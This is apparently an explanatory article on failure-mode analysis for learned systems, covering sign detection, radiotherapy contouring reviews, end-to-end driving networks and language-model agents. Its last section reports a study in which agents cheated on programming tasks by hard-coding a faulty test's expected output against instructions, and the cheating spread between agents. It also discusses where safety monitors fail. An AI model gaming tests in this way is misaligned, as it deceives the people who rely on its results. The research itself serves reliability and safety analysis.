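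P(not confirmed) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the twelve images. When *p* is 0.1, the result is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. The result would reach the limit if *p* were about 0.124.

Dmitriev and colleagues had required five detections and allowed the network to miss the sign in up to 19% of images. They used a different probability distribution, which Pai considers poorly justified. The formula above, adjusted for five detections, gives about 4 failures in 10,000 for their values, twice the limit.

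Under Pai's derivation, a fairly ordinary network that misses the sign in one image in ten can meet a much stricter limit for the whole component. This works only if the misses are spread out, but they would probably come in runs, like those of the stationary vehicle. In the extreme case, where the network detects a sign in all twelve images or in none, the component would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the limit.

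Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but responds that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements. Engineers would have to test the finished component on realistic sequences. This defence is reasonable as long as they test the component's confirmed output as well as the network's score on single images. To show with 95% confidence that the component misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

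Pai leaves false confirmations out of the derivation. Pai considers only situations in which a sign is present, assumes that nothing else at the airport looks like one, and assigns the whole allowance for malfunctions to missed signs. Pai concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic and plans to include false detections in later work.

The omission could matter a great deal, because false detections have far more opportunities to occur than missed ones. Pai assumes that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight. A ten-minute taxi contains about 500 separate runs of twelve images, nearly all of them without a sign. If the component falsely confirmed a sign in one run in 10,000, the crew would get an inadvertent alert on about one flight in twenty. With Pai's average flight of four hours, that is one alert every 80 hours, against a limit of one every 1,000 hours.

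## Automatic contouring in radiotherapy: a person at the next level

In the aircraft braking system, a missing alert counted as minor because the pilots were responsible for seeing the sign themselves. Hospitals similarly rely on a clinician to review the outlines of tumours and organs that software draws for radiotherapy before treatment begins. To test whether this review catches wrong outlines, researchers have planted errors and counted how many the reviewers find.

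Treatment starts with a CT scan, which shows the body slice by slice. A neural network draws *contours* (outlines) around the *target*, meaning the tumour and any tissue it may have spread to, and around healthy organs that the radiation should spare. Planning software adds a margin of several millimetres to the target to allow for movement. It then calculates beams that give the target its prescribed dose and keep the organs below their limits. A radiation oncologist and a medical physicist review the plan, with the physicist checking the technical side. A linear accelerator delivers the radiation, often in sessions over several weeks.

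### A prostate outline that is too small

Suppose the model outlines the prostate of a cancer patient but leaves out a strip along one side. Without the review, the illustrative row is short:

- local effect: the outline is too small;
- next-higher effect: the planning software fits the dose to the small outline, and the strip gets too little;
- end effect: cancer survives in the strip and returns, which may kill the patient (Category I).

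If the model misdraws an organ that the beams should avoid, such as the rectum, the patient may get too much radiation there and suffer lasting injury. *Contouring in transition*, a study of clinicians' views on automatic contouring, describes both chains.

The finished plan gives little sign of the error, because the planning software measures the dose inside the outline it received. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) show this with a related mistake in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*. They entered a margin of 3 mm for some prostate patients where the protocol required 4 to 6 mm. The plans met their dose targets for the volumes the software had used, so a reviewer who read only those dose figures would approve them. When measured against the correct volume, the median dose reaching at least 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 to 56.2 gray (the unit of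 radiation dose), below the required 57.

### What the published FMEAs rank highest

Radiotherapy teams commonly follow a method that a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, TG-100, published in 2016. As *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* explains, it considers failures in each step of a process, so the rows are steps and not parts of a machine. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detectability (D), then multiplies the scores:

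risk priority number (RPN) = S × O × D

A high detectability score is bad, which takes some getting used to. It means that the failure will probably reach the patient unnoticed.

Three of these FMEAs cover the same tool, the Radiation Planning Assistant, which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston develops for hospitals with few resources. The earliest, *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (2019), listed 68 failure modes but left automatic contouring for later. *Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to Evaluate Risk* (Nealon, Balter and colleagues, 2022) covered it, and their conference abstract, *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA* (2021), gives the main figures. Nair, Court and colleagues then used four language models to look for failures the experts had overlooked (*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance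 Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2026).

In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow* (2025), De Kerf, Barragan-Montero and colleagues studied a hypothetical system in which people review the result only at the end.

| | Nealon and colleagues | De Kerf and colleagues | Nair and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored | One team of physicists, planners, therapists, a physician, developers and quality staff, in twenty 90-minute meetings | Eight European centres, each with at least one oncologist, one therapist and two physicists | Physicists, developers and quality engineers |
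| Failure modes | 290, of which 126 occur only with the tool | A shared list, to which centres could add | 79 new ones, from 190 suggestions |
| Scale | 1 to 10 | Scores divided by each centre's own maximum | 1 to 10 |
| Highest-ranked | Inadequate review before approval, reliance on the tool's report, omitted checks | Inadequate review of the plan and the contours | Quality check bypassed (RPN 360) |
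| Software or users | Most high-risk failures came from over-reliance or operator error | Review riskiest, contouring close behind | 40 from software errors, 19 from operator errors; the top three all from operators |

The scores are not comparable between studies. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found 79 high-risk failure modes in contouring across the literature but warns against analysing their scores together, partly because the scales differ.

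All three studies rank people as a greater risk than software, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the European study, the average maximum risk was 0.46 for manual review and 0.44 for automatic contouring, a negligible difference given how much the centres varied. The claim of low technical risk rests on a score of 0.07 for the program that passes work from one step to the next. The highest-risk cause was that models would not generalise to unusual patients, which is a weakness of the learned component.

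The scoring method also favours this ranking. The experts in Nair and colleagues' study gave a contouring bias against some ethnic groups a detectability of 3 and planning errors in complex anatomy a 2. Two groups of users in South Africa likewise considered such errors generally detectable during review. A bypassed check got a 9 because nobody checks the reviewer. The software's errors therefore rank low on the assumption that the review works, while the failure of that review ranks at the top. A wrong outline harms a patient only if both failures occur, but the worksheet scores them in separate rows. *Risk analysis of the Unity 1.5T MR‐Linac adapt‐to‐shape workflow* avoided this by scoring every failure as if no quality checks existed.

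### Three places for the reviewer

On a worksheet with the military columns, the analyst could enter the reviewing clinician as a means of detection, a compensating provision, or a level between the model and the planning software. The illustrative table shows how each choice changes the model's row.

| Entry | Means of detection | Compensating provision | Level of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local effect | Outline is too small | Same | Same |
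| Next-higher effect | Strip gets too little dose | Strip gets too little dose unless the reviewer corrects the outline | Reviewer approves the outline unchanged, partly corrected or fully corrected |
| Failure detection method | Reviewer compares the outline with the scan | None in the software | None in the software |
| Compensating provisions | Planning margin | Reviewer; planning margin | Planning margin |
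| Failures needed for harm | One | Two | One, if a normal review lets some errors through |
| Row for the reviewer's own failures | No | Only if the analyst also lists safeguards as items | Yes, such as "approves a wrong outline" |
| End effect, severity | Cancer returns; I | Same | Same |

If the analyst lists the reviewer only as a means of detection, the effects stay the same, because that column records how somebody would discover the failure and not what they would do about it. If the reviewer is entered as a provision instead, the single-failure rule requires the analyst to assume that the review succeeds, so the chain of effects stops there and harm requires a double failure.

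Giving the reviewer a level treats the review like the tracker in the driving chain. The reviewer receives an outline and passes one on, and even a normal review may not remove the error. The most accurate of the three entries depends on what reviewers do with a wrong outline.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Most of the experiments concern errors in whole plans. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) inserted faulty plans into the weekly meetings where physicians review each other's work. The physicians caught 55% of the plans with clinically significant errors.

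*Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which eight physicists each reviewed ten automated plans, half of them with a planted error. The physicists found 68% of the errors. In a second round, with a checklist, they found 88%, though by then they also had more practice. Trainee physicists found 53% without a checklist and 70% with one. They did worst when the target covered the wrong region. None of the eight without a checklist noticed this error, and only one of the six with a checklist did.

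A test with a damaged outline went worse still. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, deleted ten slices from the outline of a target for cervical cancer, leaving visible gaps. None of the three physicists in the final round noticed. The sample is tiny, but the physicists' explanations are informative. They saw the step as an upload to get through, and contouring was not part of their usual job, so they were reluctant to question the software or the physicians. The team had given this error a detectability of 5 out of 10, which looks optimistic. (The published table also multiplies its scores of 4, 3 and 5 to 120. The product is 60.)

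The failure with the highest RPN in that study, a wrong automatic contour of a target, was barely tested. Only one physicist reviewed a set that included a target with one side missing before the team dropped the case, because physicists would be unlikely to check target contours at that stage. The remedy was to make the oncologist responsible for these contours. An analyst who enters "clinician reviews contours" without naming the clinician may be relying on somebody who doesn't consider it their job. "No one designated to validate contours" is the third-ranked failure in the 2026 study with language models.

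A useful check must also pass correct plans. In the experiment with wrong margins, two of five physicists never commented on margins and missed all the errors. The other three caught them all but passed only 13%, 31% and 63% of the correct plans. Labels that named the non-standard margins made no difference. These errors came from people entering numbers, not from a model, but like small contouring errors, they put the volume a few millimetres off.

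Hospitals use several checks in a row. The 2022 checklist study cites earlier research in which physics review alone caught 63% of errors and all checks together caught 97%. The 97% figure is probably too high for a wrong outline, because some of the checks can't reveal one. For example, measuring the beam confirms that the machine delivers the plan, but a wrong outline makes the plan itself wrong.

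### Correcting only part of the error

A reviewer may also see that an outline is wrong and still not move it far enough. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured this with 13 physicians in Essen. Software had carried the outline of a bladder-cancer target over from one scan to a later one, partly guided by organ outlines from a neural network. Each physician corrected the same cases three times, each time starting from a different method's outline, without knowing which method had produced it.

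On average, 70% of the starting error remained after physicians corrected the outlines. Individual physicians left between 43% and practically all of it. When two methods started from different errors, the outline that started worse was still worse after correction in 151 of 169 comparisons. An unclear scan can't explain this, because each comparison involved the same physician and the same scan. Physicians made the larger correction to the worse outline in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but they didn't correct it enough. More experienced physicians left somewhat less of the error.

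The test used stretches of outline where two methods differed by more than 5 mm, so its result is weaker evidence about small errors. If the 70% also held for the prostate, a missing 5 mm strip would shrink to 3.5 mm, and a 10 mm strip to 7 mm. A margin of 4 to 6 mm would roughly cover the 3.5 mm strip, leaving little for the movement the margin is meant to absorb, but would not cover the 7 mm strip. In the bladder study, even a consensus of the physicians' corrections left 23% of the test regions below 95% of the dose with a 3 mm margin, and 8% with a 7 mm margin.

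De Kerf and colleagues expect "mid-level" errors to matter most, because reviewers easily spot large errors, and small ones do little harm. An analyst could therefore split the row by error size, as with the length of a missed detection, and give each size its own effect probability β.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence against it. It is hard to tell how much of the undercorrection it explains, but other studies also suggest that it plays a part. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with mammograms in which very experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% when a supposed AI product suggested the wrong rating. The product was simulated and wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so the exact drop wouldn't apply to a hospital.

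A second reviewer may not help much if both reviewers start from the same software-generated outline. In Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, two oncologists' prostate outlines agreed more closely when they edited the software's outlines than when they drew their own (0.89 compared with 0.78, where 1 means identical). But their edited outlines of the prostate and rectum were generally no closer to an expert consensus than their hand-drawn ones. Some of the agreement may therefore come from errors in the software's outlines that both oncologists kept. New treatment plans based on the different outlines all met the hospital's criteria, so any shared errors probably had little effect on these patients.

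Reliance can also change with time. In *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,255 patients and found that clinicians edited organ outlines less after an initial period. The amount of editing alone doesn't show whether clinicians became complacent or stopped making edits that didn't matter.

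On this evidence, the reviewer should have a separate level in the analysis. A physician may notice an error but remove only a third of it, and neither the detection column nor the compensation column has a natural place for that result. With a separate level, the next-higher effect can be "reviewer approves an outline that is still 7 mm short", which becomes the failure mode on the reviewer's worksheet. The causes there would include unclear duties, time pressure and the starting outline. A software supplier may not know who will review the outlines, so it could end its worksheet at the unreviewed outline and state its assumptions about the review.

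### How a good detectability score hides a severe effect

The RPN gives detectability, the belief that somebody will catch a failure, the same weight as severity, the harm to the patient. The experts considered one failure in the 2026 list, "training content not fully understood", both dangerous (severity 9) and common (occurrence 8). With a detectability of 1, its RPN is 72, well below the threshold of 125 that Nealon and colleagues had set for action. A detectability of 2 would have raised it to 144. An outdated plan imported by mistake also has an RPN of 72, from scores of 6, 2 and 6.

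The wrong automatic contour of a target shows how much depends on trust in the review. The 2023 study scored it 5 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 6 for detectability:

| Assumption about the review | S × O × D | RPN |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers nearly always catch it (illustrative) | 5 × 9 × 2 | 90 |
| Published score | 5 × 9 × 6 | 270 |
| Reviewers usually miss it (illustrative) | 5 × 9 × 10 | 450 |

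The patient's injury is the same in all three rows. The severity of 5 is also rather low on a scale where 10 means a possible death, which suggests that the team scored a typical case rather than the worst one. MIL-STD-1629A would put the failure in Category I, and better detection would not change that, because the criticality number ranks failures within a severity category and has no factor for detection.

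In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 failures and disagreed most about detectability, even after discussion. A lower RPN after a safety improvement may therefore mean little by itself. The highest RPN in the Houston analysis fell from 486 to 288 after changes to the interface and the training, but both figures are based on the team's estimates rather than a count of errors.

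The TG-100 method partly remedies this by having teams look at the top quarter of RPNs and every failure with a severity of 8 or more. The severity rule matters because five of the severe failures in Ontario had RPNs below 27. *Safety and efficiency of a fully automatic workflow for auto segmentation* reports a similar pattern. Of the eight failure modes that the new workflow reduced, seven had a severity of at least 7, but only two had an RPN above 125.

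Rangel and colleagues prefer the *action priority* from the carmakers' AIAG & VDA handbook, a look-up table that gives severity the most weight and detectability the least. When they used the highest severity and the lowest occurrence that any physicist had given each failure, the table selected seven failures, compared with 30 under the older rules. They value the shorter list, which was also quicker to produce. But 19 of the 63 failures had a severity of 8 or 9, and the table selected only three of those. It left out "wrong plan version chosen for treatment", with a severity of 9, mainly because at least one physicist thought it was rare. For tracing end effects, checking every failure with a severity of 8 or more seems safer.

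## End-to-end driving networks and language-model agents

A reviewing clinician can have a separate level because the hospital puts the review at a fixed point between the model and the planning software. Two newer kinds of system have no such fixed point. An *end-to-end* driving network turns camera images into a path or into steering and braking commands, with no separate tracker or planner above it. A *language-model agent* chooses its own next step, so what follows it can differ from one run to the next.

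### One network from camera to path

The simulated driver in the camera study was a small end-to-end network, and carmakers now use much larger ones. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the company Wayve trains one network for the whole driving task and that Tesla has replaced its modular software with an end-to-end design. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that the modular version was "so much easier to debug", but said human values were hard to write into code.

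Waymo's design falls between the two. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model with two parts that perceive the scene. One combines camera, lidar and radar data and produces a list of objects, along with *embeddings*, strings of numbers whose meaning the network learned in training. The other is a vision-language model for unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Waymo trains the parts together, so an error in the path during training can also change how the model perceives the scene.

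NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are closer to a single network. They take in camera images and the car's recent motion, write a sentence about what the car should do and why, and generate a path for the next few seconds.

### The worksheet without a middle

The illustrative table below uses the earlier example of the stationary vehicle in fog to compare the detector's row with the row for a network that outputs only a path.

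| Column | Separate detector, tracker and planner | One driving network |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Object detector | Driving network |
| Failure mode | Stationary vehicle not in the list | Path runs through the stationary vehicle |
| Cause | Gap in the training data | Gap in the training data; network may have missed the vehicle or misjudged it |
| Local effect | Detector's list shows an empty lane | Same as the failure mode |
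| Next-higher effect | Perception system omits the vehicle | Car does not brake |
| End effect | Collision | Collision |
| Compensating provisions | Tracker's memory, radar | Separate check of the path, emergency braking |
| Severity | I | I |

In the FMECA of an end-to-end driving network, a missed detection is one possible cause instead of the failure mode. The local effect is already a driving decision, which the steering and brakes carry out, so the next-higher effect follows almost automatically. The network also has no tracker, which rules out some remedies, such as lengthening the tracker's memory.

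Czarnecki and Kuwajima's time limits still apply, because the limits depend on the car's motion and not on which part failed. An analyst can therefore split the row by how many seconds the path does not account for the vehicle. The new row also covers collisions with objects that the system had detected, which a detector's row would leave out.

*UniSTPA* (2025) extends hazard analysis to a model's internal layers. To treat those layers as levels in an FMECA, an analyst would need to be able to state each layer's function and recognise when its output is wrong, which is possible for few layers.

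### Do object lists and written reasons show what the network acted on?

Waymo's model still produces a list of objects, so an analyst could enter "object list omits the stationary vehicle" as an intermediate effect. But the decoder also receives the embeddings, which may contain information that the list lacks. The car could stop for a vehicle that the list omits, or follow a path into one that it includes. Waymo doesn't state how strongly the path depends on the list.

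A driving model's written reasons look like another substitute for the missing level, and researchers have tested how much the model's path depends on them. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the text written by four driving models and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording and compared the rest with the effect of blanking the cameras. The table gives their results for two of the models on the same set of recordings, with percentages calculated from their distances.

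| Test | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 26% of the camera effect | 0% |
| Decision rewritten as a different one | 10% | 19% |
| Decision negated | 1% | 18% |
| Path ends on the side the text states | 66 of 74 scenes | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, but contradicting the text changes the path less than deleting it does. Alpamayo-1.5's path does respond to the content of its text, but it ends on the stated side slightly less than half the time. This figure may slightly understate how well the path follows the text, because some of the stated manoeuvres are small nudges around an obstacle, and a nudge to the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction.

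In *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026), a second language model read only Alpamayo's written reason and guessed whether the planned path would come to a stop. It was right for 84.3% of 1,181 recordings, but always guessing "keeps moving" would have been right for 75.5%, because only 24.5% of the paths stopped. In 36.9% of the recordings, the same reason also appeared with the opposite outcome.

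Findings from other studies differ on how much the text matters. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shapes its actions, while the reasoning of another model, ORION, does not. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that removing the text slightly improved planning in Alpamayo 1.5, its successor and AutoVLA. These findings are compatible if the text influences the path without improving it. Training can also strengthen the link between reasoning and action. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that rewarding both better reasoning and agreement between reasoning and action raised a consistency score from 0.62 to 0.85.

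None of this justifies entering the written reason as the next-higher effect, but it may still belong in the detection column. *Drive the Thoughts* cites an experiment with disturbed sensor inputs in which Alpamayo-R1's path deviated 5.3 times as much when its written reason also changed. A sudden change of reason could therefore be a useful warning even if the reason doesn't cause the path.

Removing an object from the images gives better evidence of what the network acted on than its written reason does. When Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named as its reason, the new text never mentioned it, but the path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right and given a stopped truck as the reason. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left for another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. An analyst could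 run this test on recordings of stationary vehicles. If erasing the vehicle leaves the path unchanged, the network was not acting on it, though the test can't show whether the network failed to detect the vehicle or detected it but didn't use it.

### A monitor that checks the path

A safety monitor doesn't need to know why the network chose a path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end systems and describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. On the worksheet, this layer can take the place the tracker had in the second version of the missed-vehicle row:

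- local effect: the network proposes a path through the stationary vehicle;
- next-higher effect: the validation layer rejects the path, or accepts it;
- end effect: the car stops or takes another path, or it hits the vehicle.

The monitoring layer's value depends on where it gets its information. Waymo calls the layer independent, but also states in its 2025 account that the driving model's objects and road elements allow safety validation while the car is driving, and that the decoder produces signals for validating paths. If the layer gets its obstacle data only from the model it is checking, it cannot account for a vehicle missing from the model's output, and it accepts the path. An analyst would need to know whether the layer has a separate way of detecting obstacles before treating a collision as a double failure.

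The layer also needs information about which rules apply at a given place. Waymo described the layer in August 2026, and that autumn its cars still entered closed freeway lanes. A path into a closed lane can satisfy every physical limit, so the layer can identify it as illegal only if the software has information that the lane is closed.

### When the agent chooses the next step

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling *tools*, such as a web search, a chat system or a payment service. The software around the model, called the *harness*, carries out each call and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next step. In a multi-agent system, agents also pass messages and unfinished work to each other.

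In the car, the tracker's output always goes to the planner. An agent's output may go to a tool, to another agent or straight to the user, and the result often returns to the model that produced the output. That model is then the item analysed in one row of the worksheet and the affected item in the next.

The best-known study of how multi-agent language-model systems fail is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), expert annotators for the study's first version examined five open-source frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 failure modes, which they grouped into poor design or specification, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of results. The later dataset covers more than 1,600 recorded runs from seven frameworks, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *Coordination as an Architectural Layer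 for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that nobody can tell from a system's design which of the 14 failure modes it is most likely to have. Analysts can still use the list to suggest entries for the failure-mode column.

### How an early error becomes a failed task

The 14 failure modes mostly describe symptoms. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the underlying errors in 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In each run, they identified the earliest error that propagated to the final failure.

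| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Where the error began (median) | 18% of the way through the run |
| Distance from there to the visible failure (median) | 67% of the run |
| Recorded steps that carried it (median) | 5 |
| Runs that already contained evidence against the error | 68 of 95 |
| Runs in which an agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| Runs in which something flagged a problem | 29 |
| Runs in which a response fully removed the error | 0 |

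The first two figures come from the 88 runs in one of the two collections. With five steps between the error and the failure, a single next-higher column omits most of the chain. The symptom also doesn't reliably identify the cause. Errors in the 44 runs labelled "incorrect verification" had begun in five different ways, including invented facts, misread observations and garbled hand-overs, and each of the five would need its own row and remedy.

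Restoring the agent to an earlier state is an obvious compensating provision, but it would have been enough in only 35 of the study's 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues do not yet have a human check of its agreement. The starting points it marked were within one step of the human-labelled decisive step in 52 of 88 runs, and earlier than that step in 37. The sample contains only failures, and nobody counted the errors that agents corrected, so it can't provide the effect probability β.

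To estimate β, an analyst would have to measure how agents respond to errors they receive. Yu, Lu and colleagues did this for six workflows in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026). They measured how much each agent amplified, weakened or corrected an error, then combined the results to predict the effect on the final answer. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the outcome, compared with 0.47 for a model that predicted the outcome directly. This is fairly good evidence that tracing the intermediate steps helps when the workflow is known in advance.

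The analyst also has to decide which components count as part of the agent. Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs in one collection. In 25 of those, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels attribute the failure to some other agent in 21 of them. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which software changes a call after the model has made it and the analysis attributes the failure to the model. Listing the language model and the harness as separate items in the worksheet would let the analyst record these failures separately.

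### A wrong tool call as a worksheet row

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports seven recurring errors in tool calls: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, badly formatted output, and arguments with the wrong name, type or value. A wrong name or format will often produce an error message, but a wrong value can be more dangerous because the tool may carry out the call without returning an error.

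Wang and colleagues retell a case of this kind from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. The illustrative row below is based on that case and treats the language model as the item and the whole agent as the next-higher level.

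| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Language model |
| Function | Chooses the tool calls that complete the task |
| Failure mode | Valid call with a wrong value: message addressed to the wrong colleague |
| Cause | Model does not check who the recipient is |
| Operational mode | Getting information from a colleague |
| Local effect | Model's output names the wrong recipient |
| Next-higher effect | Agent sends the message, treats Alex as asked and waits |
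| End effect | No code copied, no server started |
| Failure detection method | No error message; the chat shows the mistake, but the agent does not act on it |
| Compensating provisions | Recipient check before sending; time limit on waiting |
| Severity | III |
| Remarks | The renamed account needs its own row, because it stays renamed after the run |

The severity applies only to this tool and this message. If the model put a wrong account number into a payment, the failure mode would be the same, but somebody could lose a lot of money. An analyst who used a single row for "wrong value in a tool call", rated by its worst potential consequence, would have to base the rating on the most dangerous tool the agent can use. Giving each tool its own row avoids that and shows which permissions would be worth removing.

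It is hard to improve the detection entry by relying on the tool's reply. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that a reply can be missing, late or inconsistent with what the system has actually done. Checking the result independently, such as by rereading the sent message, is better, but here it would help only if the agent compared the recipient with the staff directory.

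There appears to be no published FMECA that traces all three effect levels for a particular language-model agent. The closest candidates each lack part of it:

- Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, present an "AI-FMEA" that covers agents. Its summary table lists failure modes, causes, warning signals and controls, but has no column for effects.
- Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, most of whom work for the company Reins AI, use FMEA severity classes to sort alerts from an auditing agent. In 220 runs, the rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking. They rank findings but don't trace them through levels.
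- *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links risk factors, failure modes and consequences, with controls before and after the failure. All the effects share one category.

### Cheating that spreads between equals

Besides moving up a level or along a chain, as in the examples so far, effects can pass between agents that do the same job at the same level. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade workarounds. Agents could honestly fail the test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code that returned whatever the faulty test expected. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

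Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In the networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

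The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates the influence of neighbours. None of the 3,055 agents on a second problem cheated, and if the 2% includes them, part of the gap comes from the difference between the problems. The planted cheater also can't explain most of the initial 11%, because at most six of the 191 other agents in a network, about 3%, could see its code. Seeing honest teammates fail can push agents towards cheating too, which may help explain the 11%. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they could see six honest teammates who had all failed the test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

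The evidence that cheating itself spreads is stronger in the experiments where Vaid controlled what agents saw. Adding one accepted cheat to a shared record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. The effect depends heavily on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

A military worksheet has no column for effects on other items at the same level. If the analyst enters "neighbour cheated" as the cause and "agent cheats" as the failure mode, the row's failure mode is also its cause. The single-failure rule also does not hold, because one agent's failure makes others fail. Multiplying the 7% cheating rate for a lone agent by the number of agents would badly underestimate how many cheat.

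An analyst can restore an upward chain by listing the shared record as an item one level above the agents that use it. The local effect is then an agent's cheating submission, and the next-higher effect is a record from which other agents can learn to cheat. The record's own row covers what happens when they read it. In Vaid's networks, each agent saw a different set of neighbours, so the analyst would need many overlapping records or a simulation of the whole network.

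Effects can also spread sideways when a safeguard works. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, which kept nearly all of them out of the finished work. The cheats stayed in the record, though, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read it also cheated. An analyst would normally miss this spread, having entered the reviewer as a compensating provision and expected little further effect. Warnings from honest agents did more in the large networks, where they kept cheating at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.
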